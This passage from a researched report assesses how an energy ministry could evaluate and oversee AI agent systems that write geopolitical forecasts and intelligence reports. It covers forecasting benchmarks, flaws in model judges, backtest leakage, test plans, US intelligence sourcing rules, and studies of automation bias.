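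How the forecast might turn out wrong was among the three most prominent elements in 38% of the better forecaster's explanations, compared with under 10% of any single agent's. Part of this difference may be presentation, because FutureSearch had built a fixed structure into the better forecaster's explanations. It is still sensible to ask the analyst agent for the most likely reason it is wrong, and the answer may suggest a signpost.

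*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found a similar weakness in how models reasoned about a real war in the Middle East. The study covered 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, including attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker. Models saw only the news available at each moment and answered 42 questions that could be checked against later events. They reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politics with many actors and ambiguous signals. Their accounts also changed over time, from expecting quick containment to expecting a long war of attrition. Li and colleagues wrote during the war and did not intend the questions as a benchmark, so the study is better evidence of how models reason than of how often they are right. For the strait, it suggests trusting an agent's estimate of shipping delays more than its reading of the government's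 intentions.

One proposed remedy is to consult agents with specialist knowledge. *ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a profile of each expert agent, with its region, subject, past reliability, cost and known limits. For each question, the system would select a few experts that complement one another and compare their evidence when they disagree. A question about the strait might call for agents on maritime insurance, customs law and the coastal state's politics. The paper is a short outline with no measured results.

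### Agents and skilled human forecasters

The main benchmark for comparing language models with people at forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, according to Epoch AI. The human standard is superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In the older scores that *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best language model 0.122 (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals also beat bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, although one of the four gaps could be due to chance.

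The gap has since narrowed quickly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the ForecastBench rankings of 20 April 2026, in which superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9. Always giving even odds would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

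Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known answers are short-term. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches but still argues that agents are now close to human performance.

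A more technical criticism is that forecasters may score well on ForecastBench's market questions by doing little more than staying near the current market price, which the benchmark gives them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 entrants had done worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. For the strait, there may be no market on whether the coast guard will publish inspection rules. In that case, the agent would have to forecast without a market price.

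The best forecasting systems are probably now about as good as skilled people at short-term questions with clear answers, but the ministry's own agents may not be. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and it lists kinds of forecast for which nobody has shown similar success.

Conditional forecasts are the most important of these for the ministry, because every number in the insurers' row of the signpost table is a conditional probability, such as the chance that insurers cancel first if a closure is coming. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An agent could therefore give a good probability for a closure but poor ones for its signposts. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected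 gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

Forecasting the effects of an action is even harder. The insurers' cancellations are evidence that a closure is coming, but a state guarantee that persuaded them to restore cover would not stop the coast guard from opening fire. A ministry choosing what to do needs to know what its action would change, which it cannot learn from a signpost's diagnostic value.

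### From a scenario to a choice

An implication links a scenario to a decision in four steps: the scenario, the interest it affects, the available choices, and the date by which the reader has to choose. Suppose the ministry's stocks can replace 45 days of the oil that normally comes through the strait, and oil bought elsewhere takes 35 days to arrive.

| Scenario | Affected interest | Available choice | Date by which to choose |
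|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement within weeks | Money spent on oil that turns out to be unnecessary | Keep to existing contracts | None |
| Prolonged inspections | Cargoes arrive late | Draw on stocks, or order earlier | Before the first late cargo is due |
| Forcible closure | No oil arrives through the strait | Buy oil that arrives by another route | Ten days after the closure |

The last date to order is 10 days after the closure (45 minus 35). If a third of the stocks is reserved for the armed forces, the usable stocks last only 30 days, and the ministry has to order five days before the closure. Waiting for the closure would then be too late, although nothing about the strait has changed. An agent could find the published size of the stocks on the web, but probably not the reservation.

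The ministry's costs matter as much as its stocks. Suppose buying the other oil now costs 20 million more than the ministry would normally pay, and a closure without that oil would cost it 60 million. Buying is worthwhile if the probability of a closure is above 20/60, or one third. At 20% the ministry should wait, and it should still wait after the hostile speeches, which raise the probability to 21%. The cancellations raise it to 53%, and the ministry should then buy. Another country that stood to lose 200 million would have reason to buy at anything above 10%, before any signpost appears. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions. The report should also print the number, because "unlikely" covers 20 to 45%, which includes probabilities on both sides of the ministry's threshold.

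Some actions can be taken before an event occurs. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which came after the RAND report of the same title, separates shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. A person who plans to drive to a dinner can have an unreliable car repaired (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's (hedging). An agent that lists only responses to a closure would miss that the ministry could send a delegation to the talks (shaping) and pay a supplier now for the right to buy oil later (hedging).

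The missing knowledge has to come from the reader. In the Predictive Defense trial, an interviewer agent asked the customer what decision the report was for, which is a good start. The ministry could also write a short profile with its usable stocks, delivery times, contract terms, costs and the officials who can approve a purchase. Much of this is confidential, so the agent that uses it should have no access to the web. When a fact is missing, the agent can make the implication depend on it:

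> If usable stocks would last less than 35 days, replacement oil has to be ordered before the strait closes.

An official who knows the figure can apply the sentence immediately. The wording also leaves the decision to the ministry, in keeping with ODNI's rule that policy advocacy must not shape an assessment.

### Testing signposts and implications

We found no study that measures the quality of machine-written signposts or implications. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably forecast geopolitical crises or their implications. AI forecasts have improved a great deal since then, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that a system can choose good signposts or identify the options the ministry actually has.

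The ministry can test the signposts itself by giving the list to a second agent or an analyst without saying which scenario each one belongs to. If that reader cannot match a signpost to a scenario, or matches it to several, the signpost has little diagnostic value. Someone should also name the page or office where each event would be reported. During the 90 days, the ministry can record which signposts occurred, when, and whether any choice was still open. A signpost has failed if it correctly indicates a closure but appears even a day after the last date for ordering oil.

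A useful way to test the implications is to keep the scenarios the same and change the reader's profile. The system writes one report for the original reader, one for a country with ten days of oil stocks and one for a country that exports oil. If all three advise their readers to "monitor the situation and diversify supply", the agent is not using the profile. An official who buys oil for the ministry should then review the remaining choices. Before reading the report, she should write down her own list of choices, because an option that the agent never mentioned is hard to notice while reading. She should then check whether the ministry can make each choice in the report, who would have to approve it and whether the dates are right.

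## Testing a system on whole reports before it is used

A report on the strait can have sound citations and good forecasts and still be useless to the ministry if, for example, it never discusses how long the oil stocks would last. The ministry therefore also has to test whole reports, which it can do in four ways.

| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
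| Expert rubric | Experts list criteria for each question, and a person or a model judge scores the report against them | Whether the report covers what the experts expected | Whether it missed something the experts missed too |
| Blind comparison | Readers rate reports by the system and by people without knowing who wrote which | Whether readers find the system's reports as useful as an analyst's | Whether either report is true |
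| Backtest | The system writes about a past event using only information from the time | Whether its judgments and probabilities held up | How it would do on a very different event |
| Repeated runs | The system answers one question several times | How much the judgments depend on chance | Whether they are right |

### What a quality score measures

A good rubric takes a lot of work to write. According to *DREAM*, experts spent more than 2,800 hours on the rubrics for one benchmark of 101 questions, or about 28 hours per question. Many benchmarks therefore use criteria written by a language model.

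RACE, the quality score of DeepResearch Bench, compares a report with a reference report. For each question, a model writes weighted criteria for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report follows the instructions. A model judge then scores both reports against these criteria, and a result of 50 means that it scored them equally.

The model that writes the criteria cannot search the web, so it lacks the latest facts. One question was about TikTok's legal status in the United States. The criteria required the report to name the law behind the ban and give the deadline for a sale, but a report with last year's deadline could satisfy both.

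The *DREAM* researchers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, tested whether scoring methods detect outdated information. For each of 20 questions on fast-changing subjects, they produced three versions of a report, with information up to December 2025, January 2025 and January 2024. RACE's score for comprehensiveness was 50.02 for the December 2025 version and 50.04 for the January 2025 version. In the researchers' own test, an agent searches the web and turns current facts into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report mentions a joint venture agreed in December 2025. The three versions scored 79, 45 and 22 on that test, from newest to oldest.

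They also planted circular arguments and unsupported claims in reports on ten questions. RACE scores fell by only about 9% on average, and some of the flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. DREAM's score for reasoning fell by about 40%. In a third experiment, they replaced true claims with false ones, each with a source that supported it. DeepResearch Bench's citation score did not change, no matter how many of the claims were false.

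These experiments are small, and the researchers designed them to expose faults that their own test looks for. A checklist of current facts will naturally penalise an old report. But the experiments explain how a fluent report with poor support can score well. RACE gives credit for covering a subject, and nobody checks whether the report's claims about it are still true. DREAM's test is also limited by what its agent finds. If the report and the evaluating agent both rely on the coast guard spokesman, his account will pass the test.

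In a 2026 error analysis, Yu and colleagues compared RACE scores with errors during the runs. Two research systems each worked on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, and the researchers used GPT-5 to look for three kinds of error in the records, more than one of which could occur in the same run.

| | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without any of the errors | 44 | 13 |
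| Runs that ignored a contradiction or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Runs with unsupported content | 25 | 80 |
| Runs that drifted from the question | 51 | 7 |
| RACE score | 53.6 | 48.0 |

The first system made an error in more than half its runs and still scored above the reference reports. The second added unsupported content more than three times as often, but its RACE score was only 5.6 points lower. The ministry would care a great deal about the additional unsupported content, because an official can see when a report digresses into the history of the strait but not when a figure is invented. Part of the gap between the systems may come from the judge, GPT-5, which was also the model inside the better-scoring system.

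General benchmarks also provide little information about how a system handles the kind of question the ministry asks. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 415 published reports on conflicts, sanctions and similar subjects. They gave six open-weight models the right passages for 250 questions, so that a bad search could not cause a bad answer. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparisons, 47% of questions that required an inference and 70% of questions about risk.

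The 70% is a rough figure because "flawed" includes minor faults and the sample probably had only about ten risk questions. The answers were also short and came from models well below today's best. The order is still plausible, which is bad for the ministry because its question is about risk. Two thirds of the questions in this benchmark are factual, and a test with that mix would make a system look better than it would be on the question about the strait.

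### Comparisons with human writers

The most direct comparison of reports by a multi-agent system, a single agent and a person comes from a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Automatic Engineering Report Generation Using Multi-Agent Systems and Large Language Models* (Nihlstrand and Lundberg, 2025). Nihlstrand and Lundberg built a system that turns logbooks from truck tests into engineering reports, using models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Volvo engineers, apparently five of them, read one report of each kind and rated it from 1 to 7. A higher score is better on every measure, including repetition.

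| | Single agent | Several agents | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Structure | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Repetition | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Usefulness | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Factuality | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| **Average, engineers** | **3.78** | **3.60** | **5.64** |
| **Average, GPT-4o judge** | **4.88** | **4.54** | **3.74** |

The engineers found the machine-written reports about as fluent as the human one but far less useful. They commented that the multi-agent report listed the technical problems on the trip, which fill most of the logbook, but included little about the test results or what they meant. Several still thought it was a good starting point for a draft.

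The test used one report of each kind, so three new reports might rank in a different order. The gap of 0.18 between the two systems does not show that either is better. The gap in usefulness is large enough to take seriously, but only as a finding about these three reports and models from around 2024.

A study with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used many more reports, on subjects closer to the ministry's. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (Nemkova, Polat and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 combinations of country and period, such as Sudan or Ukraine over one month, three months or a year. GPT-4o and Llama 3 each wrote about all 15 with two different prompts, producing 60 reports. The system was a single model with retrieval from news, conflict databases and economic statistics, not a team of agents.

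The evaluation had three layers. The first was a set of automatic checks, including a factuality score. This score was higher when the program compared the reports with Google results (0.73 to 0.91) than with the material the system had retrieved (0.60 to 0.69), so the reports probably contained true statements that did not come from that material. Reports that passed these checks went to two senior UNDP employees, who answered seven yes-or-no questions about relevance, repetition and completeness. The reports earned 60 to 64% of the possible points. In the third layer, three model judges answered the same questions and gave the reports 78 to 100%.

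The two employees agreed with each other only moderately (κ of about 0.4 to 0.6), and some of the paper's authors also work for UNDP. Nobody compared the reports with human-written ones, so there is no baseline for judging the 60 to 64%. Nemkova and colleagues estimate, without having timed any analysts, that a draft from the system cuts an analyst's work on such a report from two weeks to one.

Another way to judge a report is by the decisions people make after reading it. *From Earnings Calls to Investment Reports* describes a team of three GPT-4.1 agents (an analyst, a writer and an editor) that Satapathy, Liew and colleagues entered in a 2025 competition. The agents wrote investment reports on 64 company earnings calls. The organisers recruited readers on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept 176 after attention checks. Each reader read 12 reports and decided whether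 to buy, hold or sell, and the organisers compared these decisions with how the shares moved over the next day, week and month.

The paper gives the accuracy of these decisions as 58.1% in some places and 52.2% in others. The lower figure fits its description of the system as ranking in the middle of the field, since the best entrants reached about 58%. Its claim that the system usually beat professional analysts is based on a model judge's assessments, not on the readers' or on share prices. Readers rated the reports 5.5 out of 7 on average, somewhat higher than the accuracy of their own decisions justified.

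*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) used the same idea to compare market digests written by people and by models, with three experienced investors and three models as the readers. The ministry could ask officials, after they read each report, whether they would buy oil elsewhere or wait. A few officials should decide without a report, so that the ministry can tell what the report added. A good decision can turn out badly, so the outcomes of a few decisions are weak evidence of how useful the reports are.

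Blind studies of machine-written reports are often this small or smaller. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) had three evaluators and three reports. In *AnalysisBank* (2026), two annotators ranked 30 sets of three financial reports by insight and agreed on the best report in 67% of the sets, compared with 33% expected by chance. Because two readers can disagree this often, a single reader's opinion is weak evidence.

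A small study can reveal a glaring fault, as the Volvo engineers' comments showed, but it cannot establish that a fault is rare. If a system makes a grave error in one report out of five, a test of three reports would contain no such error about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Where model judges go wrong

The ministry will want a model judge, because people can't read hundreds of test reports. On short answers, a model judge can be about as reliable as a person. Solopova and colleagues had three analysts score the questions and answers in their benchmark. GPT-5.4 gave the same score as each analyst 63 to 80% of the time, while the analysts matched one another 69 to 79% of the time. However, most items got the top score, which makes agreement more likely, and the analysts were the paper's authors and their colleagues.

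Judges did much worse on whole reports. In the Chalmers thesis, the GPT-4o judge ranked the human report last, although it was given the logbooks and a simulated debate for and against each report before scoring. This may be because an engineer writing from the same logbooks adds things he knows, which a judge with only the logbooks counts as errors. This judge and those in the peacebuilding study are old models, so newer ones may come closer to the experts. The ministry should measure how close they come on its own reports.

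The evidence on whether model judges prefer their own style is mixed. GPT-4o gave its own peacebuilding reports 100% and Llama's 93%. But Llama rated GPT-4o's reports above its own (82% to 78%), and a Claude model slightly preferred Llama's. GPT-4o may have favoured its own reports, or they may have been better. Using a judge from a different developer than the writer at least removes the most obvious source of bias.

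Length can mislead a judge too. A criterion such as "discusses the legal basis" rewards any report that mentions the law, and a longer report mentions more things. The ministry can test for this by padding a good report with two pages of background on the strait and scoring it again. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding length.

Omissions are harder to detect because a judge that sees only the report and its sources can check what the report says, but can't tell that the traffic figures are missing. To address this, an expert can list the essential facts before anyone sees the report, and the judge can check the report against that list. The ministry can then test the judge by deleting one of those facts from a report that experts have approved, and by adding a wrong date or an unsupported conclusion to another. A judge that misses most of these changes should not decide whether the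 system passes.

### How a backtest leaks the outcome

In a backtest, the ministry picks a past event, such as an earlier dispute over tankers, and has the system write its report as if it were the first week of that event. The ministry then compares the report's scenarios, probabilities and signposts with what happened. Only this test, of the four, measures whether the judgments were good, but it works only if the system has no information about the outcome.

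The ending can leak through training. If a model's training data include news of how the dispute ended, the model may "predict" a settlement because it has read about one. Suppose a system would get 60% of past events right by reasoning but remembers the outcome of 30% of them. Its score would be

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

and the ministry would expect 72% on the strait, where the system has nothing to remember.

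Satapathy and colleagues' sample report advises whether to buy shares in the engine maker Cummins after its results for the last quarter of 2013, more than ten years before GPT-4.1 was released. Their news tool returned only articles from the 30 days before each earnings call, which kept out later news but not anything the model had learned about later events in training. There is no evidence that the model used such knowledge, but the test cannot rule it out.

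Later web pages are the other route. A live search for an old dispute will return articles about its end. Some leaks are less obvious:

- A page with an old date may contain a paragraph that an editor added months later.
- A search engine may rank one tanker's owner first because that ship later caught fire.
- The question itself can give the outcome away, since nobody writes "the six-week tanker crisis" in the first week.

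To prevent both kinds of leak, the ministry should choose events that began after every model in the system had finished training, including the small ones that summarise pages. The agents should search only pages saved before the test date, with no access to the live web. Someone who has read only those pages should write the question. Before the test, the ministry can ask each model how the event ended, without letting it search, and drop the events it gets right in detail. A wrong answer does not prove that the event was missing from the model's training data, so the ministry can also compare scores on events from before and after the end of training. If the system does much better on the older ones, it is probably drawing on its training data. Changing the names of countries and ships gives only limited protection, because a model can still identify the event from other details.

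These rules leave few events. If a model's training ended nine months ago and each outcome takes three months to become clear, only events that began three to nine months ago qualify. The ministry would have to include port strikes, pipeline stoppages and export bans as well as disputes over tankers.

The ministry can avoid the problem entirely by testing on events whose outcomes no model can know yet. *Herculean* (2026), a set of tests for financial agents, has the agent issue a report and a rating each week for shares such as Apple and Tesla. The ministry could have its system write about several current disputes, store the dated reports and score them after 90 days. The only drawback is that it has to wait for the results.

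### Several runs of one question

Suppose the system analyses the strait five times and puts the probability of a closure at 15%, 20%, 22%, 35% and 48%. With the costs assumed earlier, the ministry should buy other oil if the probability is above one third. It would therefore wait if it relied on any of the first three reports and buy if it relied on either of the last two. An official who sees only one report cannot know that the five lead to different decisions.

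The ministry should first repeat the run with the same saved pages. It should then repeat the run with the agents searching the collection afresh each time, which adds the effect of different queries. The comparison should cover the key judgments, the probabilities and the recommended choice, and ignore differences in wording.

Three runs are too few, because if one run in five reaches a different conclusion, three runs will include such a run only 49% of the time, compared with 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. Solopova and colleagues ran each model once per question and list this among the limits of their study. When the runs disagree, the report should give the range, here 15 to 48%, because the average of 28% would not show that the choice depends on chance. Runs that agree may still share a mistake, as the Claude agent's repeated forecasts did.

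### A test plan for the energy ministry

The ministry could test its system on 20 past events with five runs each, for 100 reports in total. It should choose the events by how they began rather than how they ended. A system that always predicts a crisis would score well on a list of famous crises, but most disputes that start with a few stopped ships probably come to nothing. The developers should use ten other events to adjust prompts and should not see the 20 test events.

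People can't check 100 reports closely, so the program picks one run per event at random for them to read. The ministry fixes the pass marks before the first run, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain the failures away. The marks below are suggestions, and a ministry with more at stake would set them higher.

| Measure | How the ministry gets it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| False key claims | An analyst checks every key claim in the 20 selected reports | A key judgment rests on a false claim in at most one report |
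| Citation recall | The same analyst checks the sources of those claims | At least 95% |
| Omissions | An expert lists ten essential facts for each event beforehand | At least nine of the ten on average, and never without one that would change the choice |
| Probabilities | Brier score for all dated forecasts in the 100 reports | Better than giving each kind of event its usual frequency |
| Stability | Recommended choice in the five runs | The same in at least four runs for 18 of the 20 events |
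| Blind comparison | Officials compare the system's report with the ministry's own report from the time, for ten events | They prefer the ministry's report for at most seven |

The first pass mark separates good systems from bad ones fairly well. A system that makes such an error in 2% of its reports would pass 94% of the time, while one that makes it in 20% would pass only 7% of the time. But a system with a 10% error rate would still pass about 40% of the time, so even 20 events are too few to judge a mediocre system reliably.

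The blind comparison is a weaker test. With ten pairs, one side would have to win at least nine before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the officials' comments are more useful than the score. Using the ministry's old reports saves up to two weeks of work on each, if Nemkova and colleagues' estimate holds here, and the people who wrote them did not know the outcome either. Before the comparison, someone should put both reports in the same format. The officials should also guess which one the system wrote, because the comparison was not blind if they are nearly always right.

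A single agent with the same token budget should take the same test, for comparison with the team.

A pass applies only to the version tested. When the developer replaces a model, changes a prompt or switches to another search service, the ministry should run the test again on both the old and new versions. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent news, so the ministry will have to drop some of the 20 events, and it should keep adding others as their outcomes become known. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Rerunning five of the events every month, with the same saved pages, would reveal a large change before it affected a report that someone needs.

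## Human review and the decision to release a report

A system that passes its tests can still write a bad report on the strait, so someone has to decide whether each report goes to the minister. Intelligence agencies face the same decision, and at least one seems to have tried producing reports without human writers.

### The CIA's report and its plans

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people were involved in producing the report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) mentions only that AI generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written without human involvement, and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous.

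None of these accounts gives the report's subject, its length or the model that wrote it. They also do not state whether several agents took part, a person read the text before it left the agency, or anyone acted on it. A blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), attributes the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies, but the other accounts do not confirm this. If the attribution is right, the document may have been very different from a report on the strait, because US agencies also use "intelligence report" for the raw reporting that analysts work from. Writing up what a source said is much easier than judging what a government will do over 90 days. The disclosure therefore shows that the CIA was willing to let a machine write a whole document, but it does not show that a machine can do the ministry's task.

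Ellis's plans for analysts are more modest. Within two years, he plans for AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He said they would not do the analysts' thinking, but drafting a key judgment comes close to doing that. According to Defense One, he expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade.

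His superior, CIA Director John Ratcliffe, also wants speed. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) promised to take "smart risks" and correct course as needed, but added that only people can decide which path to follow. Neither speech makes clear whether a person must read a machine's report before its release.

### Rules on sources, disclosure and responsibility

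The most detailed US rules on sources are in Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 22 January 2015. Analysts must cite a source whenever they name it in the text, and whenever a judgment, an alternative explanation or a confidence level depends on it. They should cite the most original source they can use, which in the strait report would be the coast guard spokesman's statement rather than a newspaper's version of it.

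ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and where they agree or conflict. For the strait it might read:

> Our account of the stops depends mainly on one coast guard spokesman, whose government may want us to feel targeted. Port records confirm the destinations of four of the seven tankers. We have no source inside the coast guard.

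If analysts cite something that may change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, the agency may release a report without its full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

The directive's glossary, which bears on the CIA's report, defines a disseminated analytic product as one that an agency's analysts created and the agency "reviewed or validated" before sending it outside. A text that nobody reviewed would meet this definition only if an automatic check counts as validation. The directive predates today's language models and does not address that question.

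ICS 206-01, a standard under the same directive, covers public and commercial data. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines*, it sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including generative systems. Such a citation shows readers that AI was involved, but they also need a citation to the page the AI used.

The newest US instructions are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June and addressed to the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director, among others. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises it as an order to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft adds that commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible at every level. According to the law firm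 Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and calls for new policy on governing AI in national security systems. In June, Small Wars Journal (2026) listed standard methods for testing and validating such systems among the documents officials still had to produce.

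Making an agency head responsible does not tell an analyst which claims to check. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined that question further in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for two UK government bodies. They interviewed intelligence and assessment staff and ran an exercise with senior officials. They concluded that whoever produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the error rates of the AI behind it, and cannot leave this to the reader. They recommended standard wording for AI-related caveats and a threshold above which readers must be told that AI contributed. They also recommended keeping the main text readable for non-specialists and making technical details available on request.

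The officials in that study trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust an AI-derived finding when a non-AI source supported it. In the case of the strait, they would probably accept a machine's count of the tankers more readily than its explanation of the stops. These attitudes date from 2023 and early 2024 and may have changed since.

None of these rules binds the energy ministry, which has to write its own. It could start by adding a sentence to each report that identifies the system and version used, the parts the system drafted, and what people checked.

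### The dispute over human involvement

People can supervise a system by approving each report before it goes out, or by monitoring a stream of reports and intervening when something looks wrong. In a military parallel, people now take the first step in choosing targets, but the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI initiate an action while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal (2026).

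Advocates of less human involvement cite speed and volume. A contributor to The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. The same article reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, and suggests that open-source intelligence has made the most progress with AI. It proposes redesigning the standards for sourcing and confidence rather than dropping them. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal, envisions collection, analysis and dissemination happening at once, which leaves no obvious moment for approval. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that US intelligence could become obsolete without radical change.

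Hughes and colleagues add that refusing to use AI also has risks, because analysts who miss patterns in the data may fall short of the British standard of comprehensive coverage. They cite a 2019 Deloitte estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year.

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, also in The Cipher Brief, proposes storing every judgment as data when someone makes it, including how reliable the source seemed and how much weight the information got. Nobody could revise the entry afterwards. Once the outcome is known, the system would compute a Brier score and trace a bad forecast to the weight that caused it. The article claims only that this makes accuracy measurable, not that it makes analysts more accurate. It keeps people in charge of the questions, the sources and the weights. It disagrees with more cautious writers about whether a person must approve a finished text,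 because its proposal would let customers query the latest judgments at any time.

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues for human judgment because an agent may lack a crucial fact and adversaries now produce false information on a massive scale. He also distrusts predictions based on past behaviour. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no spy planes over the island for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Governments also react to one another, so a forecast of what they will do, unlike a weather forecast, can change the event it describes.

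Pfaff points to the parts of analysis that involve other people, such as airing dissent and building consensus. A minister can question an analyst about a judgment and hold her to the answer. *Trust but Verify*, the Princeton thesis, supports the concern about deception because its monitoring system had trouble with adversarial content.

Brenner's examples also weaken his argument, because people made the mistakes over Cuba. He adds that Israel's intelligence chief was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Human review did not guarantee good reports in ordinary times either. The CIA (2026) announced in February that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 products from the past decade because they failed to meet its standards. People presumably wrote and approved nearly all of them.

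The two sides disagree on at least three points, one of which is whether scores can replace human approval. Brier scores would show within months whether a system predicts insurers' notices well, but strait closures are so rare that a system could build up an excellent score before one ever occurred. Brenner's argument is stronger for rare events with grave consequences.

They also differ in how much harm a delay does, which depends on the decision. A two-day review would make a warning of an attack tomorrow useless, but it would do the energy ministry little harm if its last date for ordering oil is weeks away.

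Finally, they disagree about what responsibility requires. If a director is responsible for a thousand reports that nobody read, she can accept the blame for a mistake but could not have prevented it. Requiring approval before release helps her prevent mistakes only if reviewers actually find errors, which experiments can test.

### How often people miss errors in fluent text

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation on each. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%,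 and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 points. The comparison shows how much worse the doctors did with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not how they would have done without any.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. In a task somewhat like report writing, some of them had to recommend a strategy based on a spreadsheet and interview notes. The case was designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received training in using it. Newer models might well solve this case, but a reviewer can be misled in the same way whenever a model is wrong about something else.

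Time pressure does not seem to be the main reason people accept wrong advice from an AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles with an optional AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points above the unaided level when the assistant was right and 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. Later experiments added time pressure, or payment and feedback for each answer. Both changed people's overall scores, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Giving reviewers more time may therefore help less than changing how they review.

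Showing sources helps somewhat. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions using a model's responses. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong responses. People relied less on wrong responses that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves. This is a reason to show reviewers the contradictions between agents instead of having the writer agent edit them out.

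Expressions of doubt also help, but the wording matters. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Intelligence reports normally use impersonal language, so a statement of low confidence may not make readers much more careful.

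All these tasks are shorter than a report, and most of the participants were not expert reviewers. An analyst who knows the strait and has the sources open should do better. But the doctors were working in their own field, and their training did not prevent mistakes. The ministry should assume that its reviewers will miss some errors, and should plant a few in a draft to measure how many they miss.

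### Reports published with invented references

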